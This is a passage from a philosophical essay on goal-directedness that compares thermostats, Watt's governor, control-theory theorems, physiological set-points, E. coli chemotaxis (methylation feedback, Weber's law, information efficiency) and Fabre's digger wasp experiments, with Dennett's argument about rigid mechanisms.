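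Nahas draws on philosophers such as Hans Jonas and Georges Canguilhem to make a different criticism, that a goal has to belong to an agent. A torpedo's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from the people who build and use the torpedo, while an organism's purposes are intrinsic because they come from its own activity. Nahas argues that the cyberneticists tried to explain intrinsic purposes with machines that have only extrinsic ones, and so took for granted the agents who give machines their purposes. Using these machines as models also left out the fact that an animal's regulation keeps the animal alive. KLI lists a later essay by Nahas on the 1943 paper in the June 2026 issue of *Biological Theory*, alongside Winning's article.

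For an ordinary thermostat, this criticism seems right. The person who turned the dial wants the room to be warm, and the thermostat will last just as long in a cold room. But a device doesn't have a goal merely because its regulation keeps it running. Suppose a thermostat warms the battery that powers it, and the battery would fail if it froze. This device depends on its own success, yet its equations are the same as the ordinary thermostat's, and it would be strange to say that it has a purpose of its own. Nahas could agree, because *Organisms as Agents* describes an agent as pursuing a whole way of life through many coordinated activities. That may be a good account of agency, but it doesn't change how the thermostat works.

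### Nagel's account of goal-directed systems

Ernest Nagel tried to solve the problems of missing and multiple goals without appealing to agents. In *Teleology Revisited*, based on lectures given in 1977, he treats goal-directedness as a property of a system. The goal is a state that the system tends to reach or keep, so there needn't be a goal-object that sends signals. A result of a process counts as a goal only if the system makes compensating changes to bring it about.

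To exclude the marble in the bowl, Nagel also requires that the variables which compensate for each other be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of the other at a given moment. A room at 16 °C could have its heater at 500 watts or 3,000, and only the thermostat ties the two together. The force that pushes a marble back towards the bottom of a bowl depends on the marble's position, so the force and position can't vary separately.

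However, the result depends on which variables one picks. A marble can pass through any point at any speed, so its position and speed are independent at any moment, yet friction still brings it to rest at the bottom. Someone who described the marble by these two variables might therefore count it as goal-directed after all.

Nagel's account also gives surprising answers about the heated room. With proportional control and outside temperatures between 0 and 10 °C, the system keeps the room between 16 and 18 °C, so the goal is that range rather than the 20 °C set on the dial. With integral control the goal seems to be 20 °C, but the device also keeps the speed of sound in the room at about 343 metres per second, because that speed depends on the temperature. An experiment can rule out the speed of sound as the goal. Adding helium to the room makes sound travel faster, and the heater does not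 correct the change. But the lamp experiment rules out the temperature of the room in the same way and leaves the temperature of the sensor, even though people buy thermostats to control the temperature of the room.

Nagel didn't think that goal language marks off a special subject matter for biology. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Patrick Suppes discusses Nagel's point that even classical mechanics can be stated in teleological language. Physicists do this with extremal principles, which identify a body's path as the one that minimises some quantity, or at least makes it stationary. A thrown stone obeys such a principle without aiming at anything. So being able to describe a system as heading for an end, or as minimising something, is weak evidence that it has a goal.

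### Whether a governor's arms represent speed

If outward behaviour doesn't settle which state is the goal, the parts of the device might. James Watt's governor, from the 1780s, is a good case because all its parts are visible. It keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed as the load changes. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

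The governor is roughly a proportional controller. Suppose the arms are half a metre long and hang from the centre of the spindle, and the linkage weighs almost nothing. At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies cos θ = g/(lω²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. The arms stand at 45 degrees when the spindle turns about 50 times a minute. If a heavier load needs the wider valve opening that occurs when the arms are at 40 degrees, the spindle settles at about 48 turns a minute. This drop of about 2 turns a minute is the same kind of gap as in the room with proportional control.

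Tim van Gelder made Watt's governor famous among philosophers in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compares it with an imaginary computational governor that uses representations at each of a series of separate steps: it measures the engine's speed, compares the result with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve and then moves it. In Watt's governor, the engine's speed and the arms affect each other continuously and at the same time. Van Gelder argues that Watt's governor contains no representations, and that minds might work more like it than like a computer.

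Van Gelder rejects the obvious objection that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He argues that correlation isn't enough for representation, and that the simple correlation between angle and speed holds only when the engine is running steadily, because the arms take time to catch up when the speed changes. He thinks the equations for how the arms and engine affect each other explain the behaviour better than talk of representation does.

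William Bechtel's main answer, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), is that engineers put the arms there because the valve can't respond to the flywheel's speed directly. The arms carry information about the speed in a form that can move the valve, so he argues that they stand in for the speed. Bechtel accepts that this is a very simple kind of representation.

I think Bechtel has the better argument about speed. A slow thermometer also lags behind the temperature, but we don't conclude that it fails to represent temperature. Even if Bechtel is right, though, the arms represent the engine's actual speed, and a goal representation would have to represent the desired speed. The imaginary computational governor contains a value for the desired speed, but Watt's governor has no separate part for it. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the length of the arms, the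 linkage, the valve and the load together.

A part doesn't represent a goal merely because changing it changes the result. Changing the length of a rod in the linkage would make the engine settle at a different speed. If that meant the rod's length represented the desired speed, then the walls of the proportional room would represent the desired temperature, because better insulation would lower L and make the room settle closer to 20 °C. The same goes for the float in a toilet cistern, which rises with the water and shuts the valve. The cistern doesn't need a part that stands for the right level, and neither does the much older device that *The Things We Do* compares it with, which the Greek inventor Ktesibios built to keep the water in a clock at a constant level.

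An electronic thermostat comes closer to representing a goal. It stores a value for 20 °C, and a circuit compares this with the sensor's reading. A user can change the stored value without altering anything else, and with integral control the room then moves to the new temperature. This fits Okasha's description of how a system could represent a goal.

Still, the stored value is about the temperature of the room only because the circuit connects it to a thermometer. If an engineer connected the same circuit to a pressure gauge and a pump, the same value would stand for a pressure. The thermostat can only compare the value with the thermometer's reading, and can't use it to work out, for example, that someone should shut the window. I would call the stored value a goal representation of the most limited kind, and say that Watt's governor has none.

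### What two theorems about controllers prove

Two theorems seem to show that a good controller must represent something, however simple it looks. The better known is from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They measure a regulator's performance by the entropy of the outcomes, which is how unpredictable they are. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

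Suppose the outside temperature is either 0 or 10 °C, and a regulator can set a heater to 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 watts. The room settles one degree above the outside temperature for every 100 watts. If the regulator sets the heater to 2,000 watts on cold days and 1,000 on mild ones, the room always settles at 20 °C and the entropy of its temperature is zero. If it instead switches between those two powers at random on cold days, with equal probability, the room sometimes settles at 10 °C and the entropy rises.

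The theorem generalises this. Among the regulators that minimise the entropy, the simplest take one definite action in each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because it maps the system's states to its own actions. Here the whole model is "cold day, 2,000 watts; mild day, 1,000 watts". If one action were best in every state, a regulator that always took that action would count as a model too. This is much weaker than what most people mean by a model, and the theorem doesn't imply that the regulator contains a description of the system that it can consult.

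The entropy measure is even less informative about goals. A regulator that chooses 3,000 watts on cold days and 2,000 on mild ones keeps the room at 30 °C. The entropy is again zero, so by this measure the regulator is just as good as the one that keeps the room at 20 °C. Somebody has to decide separately which steady outcome is desirable.

The other theorem, the internal model principle, is more specific about what is inside a controller. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a version of it for linear systems in 1976. The theorem applies to a controller that must remove the error completely in the long run, despite a certain class of disturbances, and keep doing so if the properties of the controlled system change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbances.

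This explains why the two thermostats differ. A constant outside temperature is a constant disturbance, so the heater must keep giving a constant output when the error is zero. An integral controller can do this because it holds the power steady when the error disappears, whereas a proportional controller reduces the power to zero. Integral control still leaves an error if the outside temperature falls steadily. If it falls by one degree an hour, the heater needs an extra 100 watts every hour, and the power can keep rising only if the room stays slightly below 20 °C. The controller needs a second stage of integration to remove that error, and a part that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours to cancel a regular daily rise and fall.

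The controller therefore contains a model of the type of disturbance. The theorem also applies when the controller has to follow a changing set-point without error, but this doesn't put a particular goal into the model, since the same integrator works with a set-point of 5 °C or 30 °C. The theorem covers only controllers that remove the error completely and reliably. The proportional thermostat doesn't, so it can do without such a model, and its behaviour is still goal-directed.

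### Whether organisms have set-points

Physiologists took the thermostat as a model for homeostasis, the body's ability to keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within certain limits. *Homeostasis and Health* (Bich and Menatti, 2025) says that textbooks still teach homeostasis this way and that the model leads scientists to look for a set-point wherever a variable stays roughly constant, which it argues is often a mistake. The paper builds on *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024), which argues that the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon had a broader view of homeostasis than the cyberneticists who came after them.

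Some physiologists prefer to speak of "settling points", which are values that a variable tends towards because several processes act together, and which no mechanism need aim at. For example, suppose a person burns 30 kilocalories a day for each kilogram of body weight and eats 2,100 kilocalories a day. Their weight will settle at 70 kilograms. If illness brings it down to 65, they will burn only 1,950 kilocalories a day and slowly regain the weight. This example contains no target or controller, though someone watching might conclude that the body was defending a target of 70 kilograms. If the person starts to eat 2,400 kilocalories a day, their weight will settle at 80 kilograms.

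Fat tissue releases hormones such as leptin that affect appetite. In the set-point model, the brain compares these signals with a target level of fatness. Bich and Menatti call this model valuable but say it does not easily explain why obesity has become much more common in recent decades. They quote John Speakman and colleagues, who wrote in 2011 that the set-point "is not a 'set' point" if it changes with our social class or whether we watch television.

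This last argument is weak, because people change the set-points of thermostats all the time, and a value can be a reference value even if it later changes. A better argument is that a stable weight doesn't show that there is a reference value. The heated room supports this. Its proportional thermostat has a set-point, but the room stays at 16 °C, a settling point that depends on the walls and the weather. To find out whether a body has a set-point, physiologists have to look for a part that responds to the difference between a measured value and a reference.

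Bich and Menatti also argue that the set-point model can mislead doctors. In the early stages of type 2 diabetes, the body responds less to insulin but makes up for it by producing more. Blood sugar stays in an apparently normal range, which can delay diagnosis. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas releases glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, when blood sugar is already high. The usual feedback model predicts the opposite because it leaves out the way high blood sugar directly impairs the cells that make glucagon.

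The type 1 case is good evidence that the usual model is missing something, but the type 2 case fits feedback better than Bich and Menatti allow. If someone leaves a window slightly open in the room with integral control, the temperature will return to 20 °C and only the heater's power will show that anything is wrong. A doctor who applied that model would check insulin as well as blood sugar. Bich and Menatti add that somewhat higher blood sugar may be needed to keep the pancreas producing the extra insulin. That resembles proportional control, where the heater can keep working only if some error remains.

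Bich and Menatti argue more broadly that living things stay alive largely by changing. Body temperature varies between day and night, rises in a fever and falls a long way in hibernation, and people who move to high altitudes change physiologically in lasting ways. A steady value, they argue, is often a result of regulation rather than its target, and regulation as a whole serves to maintain the conditions an organism needs to carry on its activities. On this view, the goal belongs to the whole organism rather than to a single variable, which makes it harder to find in any one mechanism. The temperature that helps an animal fight an infection would be harmful at another time, but a mechanism that raises it needs only to respond to signs of infection.

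## How E. coli adjusts its sensitivity, and how far it is from optimal

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good place to look for a set-point, because biologists know most of the proteins that guide its swimming and can change the amount of each one. Its behaviour is goal-directed, because it swims towards chemicals such as the amino acids aspartate and serine from many starting positions and in many backgrounds. It also contains the real counterpart of the "Weber's law module" in Winning's invented dispute, but biologists can explain how the real one works.

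### From the receptors to the motors

*E. coli* is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends reliably, so it detects changes over time as it swims. When the motors of its flagella all turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then starts another run in a random direction. The cell can't steer, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising. Its runs up the gradient therefore last longer than its runs down, and over many runs it drifts towards higher concentrations.

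The receptors that detect attractants sit together in a cluster. The two most common kinds are Tar, which mainly binds aspartate, and Tsr, which mainly binds serine. The receptors are attached to CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that transfers phosphate groups). Active CheA takes phosphate from ATP and passes it to CheY, a small protein that diffuses through the cell. CheY carrying phosphate binds to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. Another protein, CheZ, speeds up the removal of the phosphate, so the signal soon fades.

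When aspartate binds to Tar, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the motors keep turning anticlockwise and the run continues. This is control in Winning's sense, because CheY supplies hardly any of the energy that turns the motors but changes their direction.

These parts alone would work only in a narrow range of concentrations. In water with plenty of aspartate, CheA would stay almost inactive, and a further rise could hardly make the cell tumble any less. A second, slower control operation prevents this. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. After a sudden rise in aspartate, tumbling almost stops, but as the receptors gain methyl groups, the cell gradually goes back to tumbling as often as before. Biologists call this exact adaptation. According to a textbook chapter, *Exact adaptation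 in the chemotaxis pathway*, it works across concentrations that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Why the activity returns to the same level

Adding methyl groups changes CheA's activity in the right direction, but that doesn't explain why the change stops at the right point. Early models assumed that the cell's reaction rates had exactly the values needed for methylation to cancel the effect of the attractant. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, Barkai and Leibler (1997) proposed a mechanism that doesn't need this fine-tuning.

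In a simplified version of their model, m is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and A is the fraction of receptors that are active. CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate R, because the cell has so many receptors for each molecule of CheR that the enzyme is always working at full speed. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, so it removes them at a rate of B·A. Therefore

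dm/dt = R − B·A.

Methylation stops changing only when A = R/B. This equation doesn't include the concentration of aspartate, so although a rise in aspartate lowers A at once, it doesn't change the level at which A settles.

Suppose R is 0.01 methyl groups per receptor per second and B is 0.03, so A settles at one third. If aspartate lowers A to 0.1, CheR keeps adding 0.01 methyl groups a second while CheB removes only 0.003. As the receptors gain methyl groups, A rises and CheB removes more, until the rates match and A is back at one third. If the aspartate is then washed away, the extra methyl groups push A above one third, and CheB removes them faster than CheR adds them until A returns to one third.

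This result depends on CheB acting only on active receptors. Suppose CheB also removed methyl groups from receptors in any state, at a rate of 0.001m. A would then settle at (0.01 − 0.001m)/0.03. If each receptor needed two methyl groups in weak aspartate and four in strong aspartate, A would settle at about 0.27 in weak aspartate and 0.2 in strong aspartate, so adaptation would be only partial.

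In Barkai and Leibler's own equation, CheB's rate levels off when many receptors are active. The rate is V·A/(K + A), where V is CheB's top speed and K is a constant, and the activity settles at K·R/(V − R). When A is much smaller than K, this is nearly the same as the simple model, with B equal to V/K. The mechanism works only if V is greater than R. Otherwise CheB could not remove methyl groups as fast as they were added, and the receptors would gain them until they had no free sites.

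The simple equation can also be written as dm/dt = B(R/B − A), which has the same form as the rule for the thermostat with integral control. The activity corresponds to the room's temperature, R/B to the set-point, and methylation, which adds up past errors, to the heater's power. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that integral control is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. The paper also argued that a cell needs some form of integral control if its adaptation is to stay exact when the amounts of its proteins change.

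However, *E. coli* has no separate part that stores the value R/B, unlike an electronic thermostat, which stores its setting of 20 °C. R/B is a ratio of two reaction rates, so in this respect the bacterium is more like Watt's governor, whose speed depends on its arms, linkage and valve together. The methylation level carries information about the concentration the cell has recently met, not about one it has yet to reach.

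The set-point also differs from the end that the swimming serves. R/B is a level of kinase activity, and a cell settles there in nearly empty water as well as in a rich broth. The cell climbs towards food through brief departures from the set-point, while the feedback keeps the receptors able to respond. The receptors don't detect food as such, because *E. coli* also swims towards methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that it can't use as food.

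Mello and Tu (2003), in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, question whether CheR always works at full speed. In their more complete model, which includes phosphate transfer, exact adaptation requires six conditions, some of which real cells may not meet. But they found that adaptation stays nearly exact over a much wider range of conditions. The equation for dm/dt is therefore best treated as a close approximation of what the cell does.

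### Changing the amounts of the enzymes

Barkai and Leibler first tested their mechanism on a computer. When they randomly doubled or halved every reaction rate and enzyme concentration in the model, more than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of exact adaptation. The adaptation time varied much more.

In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction on living cells. They took bacteria without the gene for CheR and added a copy whose activity they could control with a chemical, which let them vary the amount of CheR about a hundredfold. They then added enough aspartate to saturate the receptors, filmed the swimming cells and counted tumbles by computer. Each measurement came from ten seconds of film of 100 to 400 cells. They defined the precision of adaptation as the steady tumbling frequency of untreated cells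 divided by that of cells adapted to aspartate, so exact adaptation gives a precision of 1.

Cells without any CheR did not tumble and could not adapt. As the researchers raised CheR from 0.4 to 6 times the normal amount, the time needed to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the steady tumbling frequency rose about threefold. The precision stayed at 1 to within experimental error. They got similar results when they altered other proteins:

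| Change to the cell | Steady tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times the normal amount | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times the normal amount | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ | 1.6 | 10 | 1.10 ± 0.14 |
| CheB without the part that CheA acts on | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |

The steady tumbling frequency rose with more CheR and fell with more CheB, as R/B predicts. The changes weren't proportional to R/B, but the model doesn't predict that they should be, because CheY and the motors come between the receptors' activity and the tumbles. The adaptation times also fit the model. While a large dose of aspartate keeps A near zero, the receptors gain methyl groups at the rate R, so fifteen times as much CheR should make adaptation about fifteen times as fast. The measured adaptation was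 somewhat more than twenty times as fast.

The last row of the table helps to choose between two explanations for exact adaptation. CheA passes phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY, which makes CheB more active. Many biologists had thought this loop made adaptation exact. Alon and colleagues broke the loop by giving cells a shortened CheB, and the cells still adapted almost exactly. This is strong evidence against that explanation, and it fits Barkai and Leibler's proposal that the essential feedback comes from CheB acting only on active receptors.

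The experiment also bears on Winning's distinction between closed-ended and open-ended control. When the researchers changed the amount of CheB, the cells settled at whatever tumbling frequency the new reaction rates produced. If the enzymes had produced the original frequency of 0.44 tumbles per second because it was the best one, one would expect them to restore it.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the cells may have had little to gain from restoring the old frequency. Alon and colleagues found that cells with unusual tumbling frequencies but normal adaptation navigated about as well as ordinary ones, while mutants that adapt only partially navigate very badly even when their steady frequency is nearly normal. They thought that selection might have made exact adaptation robust because navigation depends on it, though they allowed that it could be a side effect of another function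 of the network. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) add in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that returning to the resting level doesn't by itself determine how well a cell navigates, which may also depend on factors such as how quickly it adapts.

### Weber's law and fold-change detection

If a bacterium follows Weber's law and can just detect a rise from 10 to 11 units of aspartate, then at a background of 100 units it should need a rise to 110. Fold-change detection extends this to larger changes, so that the size and timing of the whole response depend only on the ratio of the new concentration to the old. Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, cites experiments that support both properties in *E. coli*.

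Exact adaptation helps to explain them. In the standard model of the receptors, N of them switch between active and inactive together. Over the range where Weber's law holds, their activity is approximately

A = 1/(1 + L(c/K)ᴺ),

where c is the concentration of attractant, K is a constant, and L falls as the receptors gain methyl groups. Suppose N is 6 and A is one third, so that L(c/K)⁶ is 2. A 10 per cent rise in c multiplies this by 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, and A falls to 0.22.

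If the background becomes ten times as strong, the receptors gain methyl groups until A returns to one third, which means that L(c/K)⁶ is again 2. Another 10 per cent rise then lowers A to 0.22, as before, but that rise now takes ten times as many extra molecules. The cell's sensitivity to each extra molecule has therefore fallen to a tenth of what it was. This fall results from the way the receptors bind attractant and from the methylation that restores their activity, without anything having calculated what the sensitivity should be.

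In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) measured how closely real cells follow this pattern. They made small changes in aspartate concentration around three background levels and recorded how strongly CheA responded. The middle column below gives the response per unit change in concentration. The last column multiplies that by the background concentration to give the response to a given percentage change.

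| Background aspartate (micromolar) | Response per micromolar | Response to a given percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 2.51 |

If Weber's law held everywhere, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant between 1 and 10 micromolar, where the response per micromolar falls about ninefold. Between 0.1 and 1 micromolar, the response per micromolar falls by less than a third, so Weber's law fails there.

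The three measurements fit fairly well on a curve in which the response per micromolar is proportional to 1/(c + 0.81), where c is the background concentration in micromolar. On this curve, doubling the background from 10 to 20 micromolar cuts the response per micromolar by about half, but when the background doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the reduction is only about a tenth. This is the kind of input–output relation that Winning's argument requires. It is more useful than the name "Weber's law" because it also predicts where the law fails.

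### How much of the available information the cell uses

Attractant molecules reach a cell by diffusion, so they arrive at random and even a perfect sensor would make mistakes. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell could measure a concentration by counting the molecules that reach it. Accuracy improves with faster diffusion, a larger cell and a longer count. The best possible accuracy is called the Berg–Purcell limit.

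For example, suppose the concentration of aspartate is about 1 micromolar and rises by 1 per cent every tenth of a millimetre. A cell that swims straight up this gradient at 20 micrometres a second meets a rise of 0.2 per cent in one second. About 120,000 molecules reach its receptors in that time, but this number varies randomly by about 350, or 0.3 per cent. So even a perfect counter could not be sure after a one-second run that it was heading the right way.

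Berg and Purcell argued that in a typical gradient a cell could just about detect the change over one run, and concluded that the bacterium's machinery was nearly optimal. Mattingly and colleagues object that real cells may not achieve what the calculation shows is possible.

To find out, they first identified the signal that matters for climbing, which is the rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration. They then defined an information rate, which is how much the newest output adds, moment by moment, to what past outputs already indicate about that signal. No later stage in the pathway can contain more information about the signal than the arriving molecules do, so the information in the arrivals sets the physical limit. They calculated it by working out the best running estimate that anything could make from the record of past arrivals. In shallow gradients the limit comes to roughly

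½ · r · g² · σ² · τ²,

where r is the number of molecules arriving each second, g is the steepness of the gradient, σ² is the variance of the cell's speed along the gradient, and τ is how long the cell tends to keep its direction. Twice as many molecules carry twice as much information, and a gradient twice as steep carries four times as much.

The group then used measurements from single cells to calculate how much of this information is left in CheA's activity. They tracked cells as they swam and found that τ was about 1.2 seconds. To measure the response to aspartate, they held other cells still in a narrow channel and exposed each one to ten small rises and falls in concentration. They followed CheA's activity through fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ, which show when the two proteins are together. Adaptation took about seven seconds, far less than in the 1999 experiment, where the dose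 was large enough to saturate the receptors. Finally, they recorded how much CheA's activity varied when the concentration was constant.

At a background concentration of 1 micromolar in a very shallow gradient, CheA's activity in a typical cell carried about 1.4 per cent of the information in the arriving molecules, the highest share of the three backgrounds. The group's formula gives roughly 0.3 per cent at 0.1 micromolar and 0.2 per cent at 10 micromolar. The main cause of the loss is slow, random variation in CheA's activity, which lasts about nine seconds at a time and is much larger than the noise from the arriving molecules.

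In steeper gradients the figure rises to as much as 10 per cent, because a perfect sensor has less of an advantage over a poor one when the signal is strong. The rise doesn't mean that the cells count molecules more accurately there.

### Whether a noisy cell navigates badly

An earlier result from the same group seems to suggest the opposite. In 2021 Mattingly and colleagues found that a typical cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information a second in a gradient about a centimetre long. At that rate it takes about 100 seconds to gather one bit, the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information rate limits how fast a cell can climb the gradient, and the cells climbed at close to that limit.

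The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. *E. coli* loses nearly all the available information between the receptors' surface and CheA, but uses what remains nearly as well as possible.

The lost information also slows the cell less than one might expect. In Endres's simplified version of the theory, the top climbing speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate. A cell that captured all the information, instead of 1.4 per cent of it, could therefore climb at most about eight times as fast. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reports that in the group's simulations, an ideal cell climbed only a few times faster than a realistic one.

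In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres argues that low information efficiency need not mean poor navigation. *E. coli* picks each new direction at random, without working out which way the gradient points. The gradient affects only how long each run lasts. Suppose runs up the gradient last 1.1 seconds on average and runs down it last 0.9 seconds. If noise lengthens or shortens each run by 0.3 seconds with equal probability, the averages don't change, and the cell drifts up the gradient as fast as before.

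Endres contrasts this with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose larger cells compare concentrations across their own bodies and move in the direction they detect. Noise sends these cells the wrong way, and how directly they move, when measured, depends closely on the signal-to-noise ratio. At concentrations where Weber's law holds, the climbing speed of *E. coli* depends mainly on the relative steepness of the gradient and hardly at all on the number of molecules.

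Endres acknowledges that the cancelling of noise has limits. The calculation applies to shallow gradients with noise that is unrelated to the direction of the run. Slow noise that depends on the cell's recent history may not cancel, and the noise that Mattingly and colleagues measured lasts for several runs. Finding out how much this matters would require simulating swimming cells with this kind of noise or varying it in real cells.

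Endres and Mattingly's group also use different standards of comparison. Endres compares a noisy cell with one that is identical except for the noise, and finds that noise does little harm. Mattingly and colleagues compare the noisy cell with an ideal one that uses every arriving molecule. Endres's calculation fixes how strongly the cell responds to a gradient, so it doesn't show whether a cell with a better sensor could respond more strongly and climb faster. Both could therefore be right, and *E. coli* could navigate reliably but more slowly than physics allows.

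### What "optimal" depends on

Researchers who study bacteria disagree about which measure of success and which constraints an optimality model should use. Changing one constraint can greatly change how close to optimal a bacterium appears. In 2019 Brumley and colleagues estimated that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* came within a factor of about six of the physical limit, assuming that it makes a fresh estimate of the signal every tenth of a second. Mattingly and colleagues reply that a real cell can average over about 0.45 seconds. Because the precision of the best estimate depends on the cube of this time, the change puts the bacterium about 90 times further from the limit, even though its behaviour is the same in both calculations.

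Changing the measure can have as large an effect. In *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors*, Cui and Marzen (2026) calculated the most information that the on-or-off state of a receptor cluster could carry about attractant concentration when there is so little attractant that adaptation hardly matters. This maximum depends on how active the cluster is without attractant. Every strain they considered, including mutants represented by 16 sets of values, came within a few per cent of its maximum.

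Reaching this ceiling is weak evidence that selection has tuned the receptors for finding food, because one of the mutants lacks CheR. In the experiments by Alon and colleagues, cells without CheR did not tumble, so they could not navigate by changing how often they tumbled.

Other researchers measure success by how much attractant a cell encounters. Celani and Vergassola argued in 2010 that *E. coli* does well by a "maximin" standard, meaning that its way of responding gives the highest minimum uptake across all the concentration patterns it might encounter. A cell could do well by this standard and still gather very little of the information available in any particular gradient.

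Mattingly and colleagues suggest several constraints that could explain the low figure they found. The receptors have to work over a wide range of background concentrations and share their cluster with receptors for other chemicals. A better sensor might use too much energy to be worth having. Cells may also need to stay near a peak in concentration once they reach it, which is a different task from climbing. The laboratory strains also descend from bacteria that researchers selected for migrating in groups, which create steep gradients where a good sensor is less useful. Mattingly and colleagues propose measuring other individual cells and mutants. If some come much closer to the physical limit, the pathway's parts don't rule out a better sensor, and energy use or competing tasks are the more likely explanation.

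For the same reason, the figure of about 1 per cent doesn't show whether *E. coli* has the best sensitivity for each background, the property that the laboratories in Winning's invented dispute explained differently. A cell could adjust its sensitivity as well as its noisy parts allow and still capture only a small part of the information that reaches it.

The causal account doesn't depend on which measure or constraints researchers choose. CheR adds methyl groups to receptors, CheB removes them from active receptors, and CheA's activity returns to nearly the same level, whether we judge the cell by how much information it gains, how fast it climbs a gradient or how much food it gets. Biologists may need an optimality model to explain why selection favoured this arrangement over others, but they don't need one to predict that a cell with six times the normal amount of CheR will tumble more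 often than usual, take about a minute to adapt to a large dose of aspartate, and then return to the tumbling rate it had before the dose.

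## The digger wasp that repeats its nest inspection

Biologists changed the enzymes in *E. coli* to find out how it adjusts its sensitivity. They know much less about what happens inside a digger wasp, so they have mostly studied it by changing its surroundings. A female digger wasp digs a burrow in sand, paralyses prey with her sting and puts the prey in the burrow with an egg, so that the larva will have fresh food. She can do this from many starting points and after many disturbances, but one small disturbance became famous because it seemed to keep her from ever finishing.

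### Fabre's experiments

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described an experiment in 1879 on the yellow-winged *Sphex*, a wasp that hunts crickets. The wasp leaves the paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes down alone, comes back up and drags the cricket in. While a wasp was underground, Fabre moved its cricket a few inches away. The wasp came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, which never took the cricket straight in. Other wasps in the colony did the same, and so did the next year's generation.

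Fabre then tried another colony some distance away. After two or three repeats, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Its neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. At a third site, the wasps kept repeating the inspection. Fabre concluded that some colonies were cleverer than others, but that the persistent wasps were the majority.

Two of Fabre's less famous experiments suggest that digger wasps are even less flexible. In one, he used a related species that drags bush-crickets home by their antennae. When Fabre cut the antennae off, the wasp pulled by the stumps, and when the stumps were gone it pulled by one of the feelers near the mouth. When he removed the feelers too, it tried to grip the head, which was too big for its jaws. It never gripped a leg, though that would have worked, and two hours later it had abandoned both prey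 and burrow.

On another occasion, Fabre interrupted a wasp that was sealing its burrow and removed the bush-cricket with the egg on it. The wasp went in, stayed for a few moments, came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. Nearly a week later the burrow was still sealed and empty.

### Dennett's argument from the wasp

Philosophers learned of the cricket experiment from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who retold it in a 1963 book about the brain. Daniel Dennett used Wooldridge's version in "Mechanism and Responsibility", a 1973 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*. In the essay, Dennett asks whether a mechanistic explanation of what somebody does rules out explaining it by that person's reasons. Alasdair MacIntyre had argued that rational behaviour can't have sufficient causes that operate independently of deliberation, because a new argument or better information can change it. Dennett disagrees,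 but thinks MacIntyre was close to a truth about mechanisms that the wasp illustrates.

Suppose we redesign the wasp so that it drags the cricket in after two visits. It now passes Fabre's test, but it will do the wrong thing if a parasite enters the burrow after the second visit. We can add a routine for parasites, and then another for the next situation the wasp gets wrong. Dennett claims that however long we continue, some further condition will expose the mechanism's rigidity. The wasp might become so adaptable that nobody would call its behaviour a tropism (a fixed response to a stimulus), but its control system would differ from the original only in complexity. Dennett concludes that any behaviour that a finite mechanism controls must be tropistic in this extended sense.

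This is a thought experiment, and Dennett refers readers to an earlier book for the full argument. But one simple reason to believe the conclusion is that the same stimulus can call for different responses. Another inspection is worthwhile if a parasite slipped into the burrow while the wasp was fetching its cricket, but otherwise it wastes time. If the wasp can't tell from the entrance whether a parasite has entered, no rule will make it choose correctly in both cases.

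Winning draws from Dennett the requirement that a mechanistic account must explain behaviour without reference to its appropriateness. This differs slightly from Dennett's own argument, which is about how far appropriate behaviour extends. The two are connected, because a response that depends on where the cricket is, and not on what would be best, will go wrong whenever the cricket's location triggers something other than the best action. But an animal might never meet such a case, so its behaviour could be explained as Winning requires and still be appropriate throughout its life.

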